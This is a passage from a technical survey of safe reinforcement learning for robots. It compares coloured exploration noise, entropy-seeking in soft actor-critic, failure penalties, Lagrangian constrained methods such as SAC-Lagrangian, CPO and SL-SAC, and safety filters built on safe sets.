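Raffin and colleagues smoothed the exploration instead, by making the noise a function of the state. The program draws a random matrix and multiplies it by features of the current state to get the noise, so the same state always gets the same noise until the next draw. Because the state changes little from one step to the next, the noise usually changes little too.

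Another option is coloured noise, in which successive values are correlated. Its power at frequency $f$ is proportional to $f^{-\beta}$. White noise, the usual independent kind, has $\beta = 0$, pink noise has $\beta = 1$ and red noise has $\beta = 2$. The higher $\beta$ is, the more slowly the noise changes.

López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, tested 49 noise schedules, one for each combination of seven colours at the start of training and seven at the end, plus state-dependent noise as a fiftieth strategy. With each strategy, they trained soft actor-critic 30 times on each of four simulated tasks, three with a robot arm and one with a robot hand, for a total of 6,000 runs. The coloured noise affected only the robot's actions, while the updates used ordinary independent noise.

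They measured jerk as the average of

$$(a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2})^2$$

for each action dimension. For independent noise with a constant mean, this is six times the variance. An untrained policy with standard deviation 1 before squashing has a variance of about 0.39 afterwards, so its jerk should be about 2.4. López and Cruz measured 2.35 for white noise on the arm, and 0.12 for red noise.

Jerk fell less in actual training, where the policy's mean also moves. Compared with white noise, jerk was 0.53 times as high with pink noise, 0.44 times with state-dependent noise and 0.32 times with red noise. Learning was somewhat faster on average with red noise, but mainly because of the easiest task, moving the gripper to a target. No strategy had a significantly higher final success rate than white noise, and state-dependent noise led to the slowest learning and the lowest final success rate. Averaged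 over all the starting noise colours, ending training with red rather than white noise had almost no effect on learning but cut jerk by roughly 40 to 50%, depending on the task.

López and Cruz recommend red noise as the default for this type of robot learning. That seems premature for real hardware, because they calculated jerk from the commands in a simulator and measured no vibration or wear. Each run also began with 1,000 uniformly random actions, which the coloured noise did not smooth.

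Smoother exploration doesn't make violations less likely. The noise has the same distribution at any single step whatever its colour, so large deviations are just as common, but with coloured noise they come in runs. Over 50 steps, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 m/s² typically changes the cart's speed by 0.13 m/s, because most of it cancels out. If the noise kept one value for all 50 steps, the typical change would be 0.9 m/s. Red noise falls between these extremes. It is also likely to still be pushing the cart forward when the cart nears the wall, because a run of forward noise often took it there. In the arm simulation, when only noise drove the arm, the gripper's average maximum distance from its starting point rose from 24.5 cm with white noise to 61.4 cm with red. López and Cruz acknowledge that correlated noise can drive a robot into the limits of its workspace.

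### Which harms are sets of states

The case for safety filters depends on designers being able to define the harm as a set of states to avoid. Falls and joint-limit violations fit this definition well because a robot already measures its tilt and joint angles, and a single reading shows whether it has crossed a limit.

A failure set can include overheating if the state includes motor temperature. The knee motors of the cheaper Open Ant repeatedly gave overheating warnings, so Lupu and colleagues loaded the robot until its joints couldn't move and kept commanding a downward torque. After about half an hour, one motor reached its 72 °C limit and shut down. The robot's software can add motor temperatures and loads to the policy's inputs, so a designer could put every state at or above a chosen temperature into the failure set.

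Adding temperature also changes which fallback policies are safe. Lupu and colleagues calculated that when the cheaper robot stands on two bent legs, each knee needs a torque of 0.54 N·m, but its motors can sustain only 0.28 N·m. A filter that stopped the robot mid-stride and held it there would therefore overheat the knees. On four legs, the same formula gives 0.27 N·m, just within the limit.

Contact is harder to limit because many robots don't measure it. In Lu and colleagues' bead task, the policy received camera images, the position and orientation of the end of the arm, and the state of the gripper, but no measurement of contact force. A designer could add a force sensor or forbid positions below the height of the table. The second option needs no new hardware but only covers objects whose position the designer knows in advance. The Open Ant had the same problem with its power and data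 cables. Its legs sometimes got caught in them and an experimenter had to stop the run, but none of the robot's 24 standard measurements gives the position of a cable.

Wear fits the premise least well. On paper, one can add a variable $w$ for accumulated wear, with

$$w' = w + g(s,a), \qquad g(s,a) \ge 0,$$

and count any state with $w \ge w_{\max}$ as a failure. But the function $g$ is usually unknown, and the Open Ant had no sensor for the holes in its feet. Wear can also undermine a filter's model. The worn feet were no longer as strong, and dust from the wooden floor changed their grip.

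Even with a perfect $g$, the filter would let the robot move roughly until $w$ was close to the limit, then hold it still permanently. Wear never decreases, so the robot can avoid failure forever only by stopping before $w$ reaches the limit. A designer could let the limit rise with time, say by a fixed amount each day, and the filter would then stop the robot for the rest of any day on which it had used up its allowance. This rule is workable, but it limits only total wear and does not account for which movements are useful enough to justify the wear they cause.

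## Whether seeking entropy makes the learned policy safer

Soft actor-critic's randomness causes accidents during training, but the policy it learns could still be safe. Two papers seem to disagree about this. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) argue in *Viability of Future Actions* that an entropy-seeking policy stays away from danger. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) argue in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that entropy can lead a policy into states from which it can't recover. I think both effects have the same cause, and which one appears depends mostly on how heavily the reward penalises failure.

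### Fewer safe actions near a limit

Suppose a policy must never take an action that makes failure unavoidable. If $n(s)$ actions are safe in state $s$, the policy's entropy there is highest when it picks uniformly among them, so

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) \le \ln n(s).$$

For continuous actions, the width of the safe range replaces $n(s)$. When the cart is 1.3075 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, accelerations from −2 to 1.0 m/s² are safe. This is three quarters of the full range, so the bound is 0.29 lower than it is far from the wall. At 1.1 m and the same speed, only about a quarter of the range is safe, and the bound is 1.4 lower than it is far from the wall. At 1 m, only full braking is safe, and the bound drops to minus infinity.

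Since soft actor-critic maximises future entropy as well as reward, a safe policy has a reason to avoid such states before it reaches them. It doesn't rule out every action that leads towards them, because that would cost entropy too. It makes those actions less likely, and the effect fades with distance. (A filter weakens it, because the learner still gets credit for the entropy of proposals that the filter replaces.)

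Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a fenced cliff in a grid world. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the right-hand column, and three squares in the middle of the bottom row are the cliff. The agent normally has four moves, but next to the cliff the move over the edge is unavailable, which lowers the upper bound on entropy there from $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Each move before the target gives a reward of $-1$. At low temperatures the policy's most likely path runs close to the cliff, and as the temperature rises the path moves away from it and gets longer. When the agent maximizes only entropy, with no reward, its most likely move from the left side is towards the top left corner, and it doesn't head for the target.

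### How large a failure penalty has to be

A safety filter requires knowing in advance which actions are unsafe. Without that knowledge, a designer can subtract a penalty $p$ from the reward whenever the system enters the failure set. *Safe Value Functions* (2021), an earlier paper by Massiani and other colleagues, showed for ordinary reinforcement learning that if $p$ is above some finite value, every optimal policy is safe and earns as much as the best safe policy.

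With entropy in the objective, no finite penalty rules out unsafe actions entirely, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. Massiani and colleagues proved a weaker result for finite problems with deterministic dynamics. For any temperature and any small $\delta$, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action below $\delta$ in every state from which failure is still avoidable. A large enough penalty also brings the policy arbitrarily close to the best policy restricted to safe actions. Once $\delta$ is small enough, the policy's *mode*, its most likely action in each state, is completely safe. The mode is usually what runs after training.

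The proof compares two values. A safe policy never pays the penalty, so the value of safe actions stays above a fixed floor, while the value of unsafe actions falls as $p$ grows. To get below $\delta$, it is sufficient that

$$p > \frac{c_1 + \alpha\,(c_2 + \ln(1/\delta))}{c_3}.$$

Here $c_1$ depends on the rewards and $c_2$ on the number of actions, and both depend on the discount factor. $c_3$ is the smallest discounted share of the penalty that an unsafe action can incur. If the penalty arrives only at the failure, a long delay between the unsafe action and the failure makes $c_3$ small. In the cart example, the crash comes eight steps after the mistake, so discounting at 0.99 per step reduces the penalty by only 8%. If the failure came 500 steps after the mistake, less than 1% of the penalty would be left.

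The temperature in the numerator can make the policy less safe. In a second version of the grid world, an agent that falls off the cliff stays at the bottom permanently. All four moves remain available there and have the same result, so the agent can act at random and collect $\ln 4$ of entropy at every step. At the paper's discount factor of 0.95, this is worth $27.7\alpha$ in total, while the penalty $p$ applies only once. If the temperature rises while $p$ stays fixed, the optimal policy approaches uniform randomness, and an agent next to the cliff steps off it one time in four. Massiani and colleagues also found numerically that policies became safer with larger penalties and less safe with higher temperatures.

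Ending the episode at failure stops the agent from collecting further entropy, which Massiani and colleagues describe as an additional penalty. That is right for a finite set of actions, where entropy is never negative. For continuous actions entropy can be negative, and crashing then spares the agent further losses. With the cart's usual entropy target of −1 and a temperature of 0.13, the entropy term averages −0.13 per step, or about −13 over the discounted future. The crash penalty would have to outweigh this loss as well.

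### Robustness to action noise

To see whether keeping a distance helps in practice, Massiani and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on two simulated machines at ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, with 25 runs at each. They then ran the mode of each policy for 100 episodes with uniform random noise added to its actions, and counted the episodes without a failure.

One machine was a pendulum that started upright and failed if it tilted by 90 degrees, which incurred a penalty of 90. The reward was highest at a tilt of 40 degrees, which the motor was too weak to hold. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum more upright and earned less reward. The motor command ranged from −2 to 2. With noise of up to 1 in either direction, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, compared with 96% for those trained at 0.2. With noise as strong as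 the motor, the rates were 0% at 0.1 and 66% at 0.9.

The results for the hopper, a one-legged robot, were less regular. With noise of up to half the command range, its success rate was 31% at a temperature of 0.1, 30% at 0.3, 92% at 0.8 and 83% at 1.0. Even without noise, the policies trained at 1.0 failed in 11% of episodes. Some of the hoppers trained at high temperatures had learned to stand still instead of hopping, which made them robust. The paper gives the hopper's failure penalty as 500 in the text and 300 in its table of settings. The discrepancy matters because the argument depends on the ratio of penalty to temperature.

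These experiments support the claim for moderate temperatures, but no one has proved it yet. Massiani and colleagues proved that a safe policy's cumulative entropy rises with the temperature, and they use cumulative entropy to measure robustness. They showed only empirically that policies with more cumulative entropy withstand more noise, and they leave the proof to future work.

### A state where every action is equally bad

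Zhang and colleagues start with a toy problem with two decisions, where each action is a number between −1 and 1. At the start, a negative action leads to a "good" state and any other action leads to a "bad" one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The discount factor is 0.99 and the temperature is 1.

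An ordinary learner should choose the good state and then act precisely. For an entropy-seeking learner, the soft value of each state is the logarithm of the integral of $\exp(Q)$ over the actions:

$$V_{\text{good}} = \ln(0.2\,e^{1} + 1.8\,e^{-20}) \approx -0.61, \qquad V_{\text{bad}} = \ln(2\,e^{-1}) \approx -0.31.$$

Discounting these values by one step gives −0.60 for the good state and −0.30 for the bad state. The ideal policy would therefore only mildly prefer the bad state, choosing the good one 43% of the time. Soft actor-critic went to the bad state almost every time. Its policy is a squashed Gaussian, which has to be very narrow in the good state to keep its tails out of the −20 region, and so loses more entropy. For the trained policies, Zhang and colleagues calculated values of −1.70 for the good state and −0.49 for the bad state. PPO, run without an entropy bonus, learned to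 choose the good state.

The entropy bound applies here too, because a policy that acts well in the good state can use only a tenth of the action range. Its entropy there is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ lower than in the bad state, and the reward is 2 higher, which is too little to offset the lower entropy.

Zhang and colleagues don't work out what it would take to reverse the preference, but this follows from their formulas. If the bad state costs $p$ instead of 1, the good state has the higher value when

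$$1 + p > \ln 10, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 1.30.$$

The paper's appendix gives a matching range. An entropy-seeking learner prefers the bad state, and an ordinary one doesn't, when the final reward there is between −1.30, the threshold above, and 1. Discounting the final rewards by one more step would move the threshold for $p$ to 1.33. With $p = 5$, the ideal policy chooses the good state about 97% of the time. Lowering the temperature also works, because the entropy advantage is $\alpha \ln 10$. With the original rewards, the preference reverses once $\alpha$ is below 0.87.

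The two papers are consistent, because the bottom of the cliff, like the bad state in the toy problem, is a state where every action is equally bad, and a large enough penalty keeps the policy away from both. Whether the toy policy is unsafe depends on what the numbers stand for. If −20 is a crash and −1 is a task left undone, the entropy-seeking policy makes the cautious choice, like the hopper that stands still, but if the bad state is itself the accident, its penalty is too low.

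The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues generalises the toy problem. In any decision problem with continuous actions, one can add states that make the best entropy-seeking policy arbitrarily bad, and in the extreme case the worst available, while leaving the best ordinary policy unchanged. This doesn't contradict the penalty theorem of Massiani and colleagues, which lets the designer choose the penalty to suit a given temperature, whereas Zhang and colleagues choose the rewards to suit it. Zhang and colleagues' theorem proves that entropy traps can exist, but not that they are common.

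### Vehicles, quadrotors and quadrupeds

Zhang and colleagues looked for such traps in three simulated control tasks: steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a path by setting its four rotor speeds, and making a small four-legged robot walk. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO on all three, but it learned well on a simplified quadrotor for which the program fixed two of the rotors.

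That comparison alone can't show that entropy was responsible, since the two algorithms differ in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an additional critic on the same data, without the entropy term. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, the action with the highest soft value took it further off, while the critic without entropy favoured steering back, as PPO did. They then built SAC-AdaEnt, a variant that updates the policy with the entropy-free critic wherever the two critics disagree strongly. The table gives the mean return, where higher is better, and the standard deviation.

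| Version | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor result is the clearest, since on the vehicle the spread between runs is about as large as the improvement. Tuning the temperature automatically improved results on the vehicle but worsened them on the quadrotor. This makes sense if the problem is confined to a few critical states, because tuning changes the temperature in every state.

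These tasks went wrong at a temperature of 0.2, while the toy problem, which lasts two steps, goes wrong only above 0.87. In a longer task, an entropy advantage can add up over more steps. If a vehicle off the track can keep an advantage of $\ln 10$ for a long time, the total reaches as much as $0.2 \times 2.30 \times 100 = 46$ at a discount factor of 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues measured return, not violations, which limits what their results show about safety. Their vehicle and quadrotor rewards penalise distance from the target, and the quadrotor's also penalises tilt, but neither includes a separate penalty for failure. The experiments show the effect of entropy when the penalty for drifting away grows only gradually, so they don't test the remedy Massiani and colleagues propose.

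Zhang and colleagues also report tasks where the same effect of the entropy bonus helped. Soft actor-critic got around a wall that PPO never got past. Partway through training, the hopper leaned forward into a risky pose, although the entropy-free critic rated a more stable pose higher, and the lean led to a better gait. In the experiments of Massiani and colleagues, however, more entropy made the hopper's final gait slower and more cautious, so an entropy bonus doesn't inherently favour either risk or caution.

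### Robust return and robust safety

Much of soft actor-critic's reputation for robustness concerns return. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that entropy-seeking learning maximises a lower bound on the worst return over a set of altered dynamics. The set grows with the policy's entropy. To get this guarantee for a reward $r$, however, the learner has to train on a different, pessimistic reward, made from the logarithm of $r$ and a term for how unpredictable the dynamics are.

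In one simulation, a robot arm had to push a puck to a goal, and an obstacle was added only after training. The policy from soft actor-critic often got around the obstacle, while the one from TD3 almost always hit it. That is good for the average return, but the soft actor-critic policy still hit the obstacle sometimes. In another task, the reward included a large penalty for entering certain regions, so the entropy-seeking policy acted more precisely near them and more randomly elsewhere, which is closer to what safety requires.

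Even the robustness of return is in dispute. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained with an entropy bonus on their actions coped poorly with a new obstacle in a similar pushing task. Adding a bonus for visiting many different states worked better. The two results may be compatible, because Ashlag and colleagues used PPO and kept the bonus small enough to reduce the normal return by less than 5%, whereas Eysenbach and Levine found robustness only with large bonuses. In a grid world, the action bonus helped more against small scattered obstacles than against one large wall.

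Ashlag and colleagues also proved that for any temperature and any chosen amount, there is a problem in which seeking entropy lowers the average return of the worst runs by that amount. The entropy term doesn't distinguish between a varied set of good outcomes and a set that includes a few disasters, so the reward has to do that.

A designer who relies on a failure penalty therefore has to match it to the temperature. Automatic tuning makes this harder because the temperature can rise during training, so a penalty that is large enough early on may be too small later.

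## Constrained reinforcement learning and safety on average

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on acceptable harm instead of fixing a failure penalty in advance, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the policy's behaviour meets that limit. No filter checks the policy's actions before they reach the motors, so safety depends entirely on what the policy learns.

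### A cost and a budget

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a second signal to the usual set-up, a *cost* $c$ that the learner receives at each step alongside the reward. The designer also sets a *budget* $b$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le b.$$

Suppose the cost is 1 when the cart hits the wall and 0 otherwise, and a crash ends the episode. The expected total cost is then the probability that an episode ends in a crash. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost is within the budget. Many papers discount costs in the same way as rewards, so later crashes count for less.

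Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They had two objections to fixed penalties. First, a designer can't check before training whether a penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the policy is unsafe, and if it is too large, the learner may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that leads to a safe final policy doesn't ensure safety during training. A budget resolves the first objection, but it resolves the second only if the algorithm stays within the budget while it learns, which the most common algorithm doesn't do.

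Ray and colleagues also considered the criticism that a badly written cost function fails just as a badly written reward does. They replied that people can help to define costs too, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward does. That is plausible, but the designer still has to specify the harm, just as they do for a safety filter.

### A second price in soft actor-critic

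Soft actor-critic already adjusts one Lagrange multiplier, the temperature, to keep its entropy at a target. *SAC-Lagrangian* adds another, $\lambda$, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Ha and colleagues developed it for a walking robot, with a limit on the cost at each step. *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes the version with a limit on the total cost.

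The learner stores the cost of each step in the replay buffer. A second critic, $Q_c(s,a)$, learns to estimate the future cost that follows an action, just as the ordinary critic $Q_r$ does for reward. The policy then maximises the average of

$$Q_r(s,a) - \alpha \ln\pi(a|s) - \lambda\, Q_c(s,a),$$

and the multiplier follows the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - b)\big),$$

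where $J_c$ is the current policy's expected total cost and $\eta$ is a step size. While the cost is over budget, $\lambda$ rises. When the cost is under budget, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero.

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, so almost any unconstrained algorithm can do it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that the procedure converges to the best policy within the budget in the limit of infinite data. With neural networks and finite data, it can fail in ways the theory doesn't cover. Training favors actions with a low estimated cost, so the policy tends to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which the cost estimate fell to about −800, although the true cost could only lie between 0 and 100,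 and the return collapsed. Forbidding negative estimates fixed this.

### Why the crashes come first

Suppose the cart can approach the loading mark fast or slowly. The fast approach earns 2 more in return but ends in a crash 20% of the time, and the slow one never does. The budget is 0.01, or one crash per hundred episodes. Treat the approach as a single choice and assume that the policy responds to $\lambda$ immediately and perfectly. At a temperature of 0.2, the ideal policy then chooses the fast approach with log-odds

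$$\frac{2 - 0.2\lambda}{0.2} = 10 - \lambda.$$

The multiplier starts at 0, and the program updates it after every round of 100 episodes with $\eta = 10$.

| Round | Multiplier | Fast approaches | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 92% | 18.4 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 67% | 13.3 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 37% | 7.4 |
| 8 | 11.2 | 24% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 14% | 2.8 |

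In the first three rounds, the penalty for crashing rises steadily, but the cart's behaviour hardly changes. After 1,000 episodes, the cart has crashed about 130 times, against a budget of 10, and is still over budget.

A better critic wouldn't help. As long as the multiplier never returns to zero, it equals $\eta$ times the sum of all past excesses over the budget. In this example, the multiplier that meets the budget is 12.9. To get there from 0, the excess crash rates have to add up to 1.29, which means 129 crashes beyond the budget, however they are spread over the rounds. A step size ten times as large would cut this to 13. But then one crash more or less in a round would move the multiplier by 1 and change the odds of the fast approach by a factor of 2.7, so the policy would vary widely with chance. The designer could also start the multiplier higher, but that requires guessing the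 right penalty in advance.

In control engineering, a controller that responds only to the sum of past errors is called an integral controller, and it tends to react slowly and overshoot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, tested the standard rule with four algorithms, including PPO and TD3 but not soft actor-critic, on two simulated driving tasks. Costs were over budget for 55% to 81% of training. A rule that also responds to the current excess and its trend did better in nearly every case. Their own rule reduced the proportion further, to between 29% and 71%. It includes a moving budget that starts at the learner's current cost and tightens smoothly towards the real one, so it deliberately permits excess costs early on.

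The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing Lagrangian methods with a hard safety filter, because the policy can break the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting.

### Checking every update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO, introduced an algorithm that tries to keep each new policy within the budget instead of waiting for a price to rise. It first collects data with the current policy $\pi_k$. From this it estimates two advantages for each action: how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average action in that state ($A_r$), and how much more cost ($A_c$). With discounted costs, the next policy solves

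$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[A_r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_c]}{1-\gamma} \le b, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The left-hand side of the first constraint predicts the new policy's cost. The prediction uses the states that the old policy visited, so it is accurate only if the two policies behave similarly. The second constraint, the *trust region*, keeps them similar.

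The original CPO paper proves a nonzero limit on how far over budget a single update can take the policy. The practical algorithm replaces reward and cost with linear approximations to make the problem solvable for a neural network. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) points out that the resulting errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from constraint violations, and that recovery doesn't always work well. CPO is also on-policy, so it can't reuse old data, which is soft actor-critic's main advantage on hardware.

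Ray and colleagues tested these ideas on Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks with a new random layout in each episode. They compared CPO with PPO and TRPO, an older trust-region algorithm, running the latter two with and without a Lagrange multiplier. CPO did poorly compared with the Lagrangian versions. In its *Safety Gym* announcement, OpenAI called this surprising because it overturned an earlier result, and said that the hardest tasks might be beyond the methods of the time.

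Ray and colleagues also recommended reporting the average cost over all of training, because testing only the finished policy leaves out the harm done while learning. Later benchmark tables often list only the finished policy's cost.

### One crash in a hundred

Suppose training has finished and the cart's policy meets its budget exactly. It still takes the fast approach in 5% of episodes and crashes in a fifth of those. At 100 episodes a day, it crashes once a day on average. Even the best policy under the constraint crashes this often, because the fast approach earns more reward and the policy therefore uses the whole budget.

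An average also hides how the harm is distributed. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode has the same expected cost as one that incurs 100 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. *Worst-case soft actor-critic* (WCSAC) addresses this by limiting the *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{1-\varepsilon}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

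Here $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of outcomes doesn't exceed. WCSAC's cost critic estimates this whole curve instead of a single average, and WCSAC penalizes the policy by $\lambda$ times the average of the curve's upper end. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that average is 1 for the steady policy and 2 for the erratic one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 100 for the erratic one.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) shows that if the expected cost is at most $b$, the average cost over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes can still be as high as $b/\varepsilon$. The erratic policy reaches this limit.

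For a harm that happens at most once per episode, such as a crash, though, a "worst-case" constraint is the same as a constraint on the average with a smaller budget. If an episode has a crash with probability $p$ and each crash has a cost of 1, then $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon = p/\varepsilon$ as long as $p \le \varepsilon$. Keeping this at or below $b$ requires $p \le \varepsilon b$. With $b = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the constraint still allows one crash in 200 episodes. The method helps more with costs that vary in size, such as the time spent above a speed limit.

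### Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic

Keswani and colleagues' own algorithm, SL-SAC, changes WCSAC in two main ways. It trains three pairs of reward critics with random noise in their updates, so that their estimates differ more and are less likely to share errors. It also adjusts the multiplier using the costs of recent episodes instead of the cost critic's estimates. If the cost critic underestimates the danger early on, WCSAC's multiplier stays too low, while SL-SAC's still responds to the costs incurred.

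They trained each algorithm five times on ten simulated tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode, then ran the finished policies without randomness. In the velocity tasks, each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. In the other tasks, the cost comes from touching walls or entering hazard zones. The table shows half of the results, with the return first and the cost second.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | SL-SAC |
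|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, velocity | 1,707 / 13.7 | 2,846 / 10.6 | 3,104 / 3.6 |
| Walker, velocity | 2,582 / 28.2 | 2,705 / 29.1 | 3,004 / 5.1 |
| Hopper, velocity | 935 / 18.6 | 1,040 / 15.4 | 1,293 / 12.5 |
| Car, goal | 11.9 / 17.3 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 10.1 |
| Point, circle | 71.6 / 29.0 | 36.4 / 10.7 | 46.7 / 19.2 |

SAC-Lagrangian ended over the cost budget on four of the ten tasks, WCSAC on one and SL-SAC on none. SL-SAC also had the lowest cost on seven tasks, including one where it tied with WCSAC at zero. Its returns were less consistent. It had the highest return of any method within the budget on four tasks, but on the point robot's circle task, a Lagrangian version of TD3 had a return of 69.6 at a cost of only 4.0.

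These figures are also averages. On the hopper task, SL-SAC's cost averaged 12.5 across the five training runs, with a spread of 23.4. Because costs can't be negative, at least one run must have ended well over budget. Keswani and colleagues also prove a limit on how often an episode exceeds the budget, under an assumption about the shape of the cost distribution's tail. At their setting of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the limit is about 18% of episodes.

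The table says nothing about safety during training. The multiplier didn't change at all in the first 100,000 steps.

The most relevant result for collisions comes from MetaDrive, a driving simulator with random roads and traffic. The cost was 1 for hitting something or leaving the road, and the budget was 0.1 per episode. SL-SAC and WCSAC did best, but every method stayed over budget, which Keswani and colleagues attribute to the unpredictable traffic. Other work has also had trouble with small budgets. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that a Lagrangian learner with a budget of 0.01 had hard-violation rates of 8% on a simulated pendulum and 35% on a quadrotor, while a version that overrode dangerous actions had no hard violations.

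### A budget of zero

If the budget is zero, even a rare catastrophe is no longer acceptable. Costs can't be negative, so an expected cost of zero means the probability of a crash is zero. In theory, the learner must then meet the same requirement as a safety filter and never enter the failure set.

SAC-Lagrangian can't solve this problem, because its policy, like that of soft actor-critic, never rules out an action completely. The multiplier has no equilibrium either. With $b = 0$, its update is never negative, so $\lambda$ rises with every crash and never comes down. (A learned estimate of danger can also override actions instead of just making them less attractive, but then it works as a filter.)

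In theory, a learner that starts with some knowledge can partly avoid this problem. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes a finite number of states and actions and a known policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. Its algorithm runs this policy until it has enough data, then considers only policies that would stay within the budget even on a pessimistic estimate of their cost. Among these, it picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. With a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, every policy it runs has an expected cost within the budget. If no policy below the budget is known in advance, a second algorithm keeps the total excess over the budget below a constant, however long training lasts.

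This is a real guarantee during learning, which the multiplier rule doesn't have. But "zero violation" here means that the expected cost never exceeds the budget, and with a budget of 0.01, one episode in a hundred may still end in a crash. The result also excludes a budget of zero, because no policy can have an expected cost strictly below it. As the budget approaches $c_0$, the guarantee on learning speed disappears. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total reward lost by learning grows at most like

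$$\frac{H^3}{b - c_0}\sqrt{S^3 A K},$$

leaving out logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with $K$. Suppose we divide the cart's distances and speeds into 1,000 states and its accelerations into 10 actions, with 100 steps per episode, $b = 0.01$ and $c_0 = 0$. The average loss per episode then falls below the largest possible return only after about $10^{22}$ episodes. Upper bounds like this are often very loose, so the algorithm could be much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

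*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea with neural networks. It first trains a guide policy with SAC-Lagrangian in a simulator or a laboratory, where violations are acceptable. The guide's training uses costs and a bonus for moving around, but no task reward. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task. In the better of two versions, the student controls each episode until the first cost occurs, and the guide takes over for the rest. The student also gets a bonus for acting like the guide, weighted by the multiplier, so it imitates the guide more while its own behaviour is unsafe.

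This version stayed within the budget throughout training on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs each. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO went over budget early on the two easier tasks and never reached safe performance on the hardest one. Simply continuing to train a pretrained policy didn't prevent these failures.

However, the guide takes over only after something unsafe has happened. This works if the first unsafe event is briefly entering a hazard zone, but not if it is a crash. The theory behind the transfer also assumes that actions have the same expected costs in the real task as in the practice environment, which is as demanding as a filter's requirement for an accurate model.

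### Costs that can be averaged

SAC-Lagrangian only needs the cost of each step after it has happened, not a model of the machine or a safe set. It can therefore work where nobody can predict the effect of an action well enough to build a filter.

It also suits harms whose average matters. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to building control, with discomfort as the cost. A room that is slightly too cold for an hour is not catastrophic, and the occupants care about how often it happens.

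Wear is another good candidate for constrained reinforcement learning, even though it fits a safety filter badly. A multiplier sets a penalty for each unit of wear, so the policy learns to accept wear only where the reward justifies it. If the robot exceeds its wear limit for a few days while the multiplier adjusts, its gears wear out a little sooner. The designer still needs a way to measure wear at each step.

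## Safety as a set of states, and how filters are computed

A safety filter has to prevent every crash, whereas a cost budget only limits how often crashes happen on average. The filter's designer must therefore work out, for each state, which actions leave the machine a way to avoid failure. Control engineers do this with sets of states. The main ways to compute a filter differ in how they represent these sets and in how much computation they can finish before the machine starts moving.

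### Failure set, safe set and safe actions

The cart's *failure set* $F$ contains the states with $d < 0$, so the cart may come to rest touching the wall but may not push into it.

Being outside the failure set is not enough, because the cart may already be too fast to stop. Write $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. A set of states $\Omega$ is a *safe set* if

1. it contains no failure states, and
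2. for every state $s$ in $\Omega$, there is at least one action $a$ for which $f(s,a)$ is also in $\Omega$.

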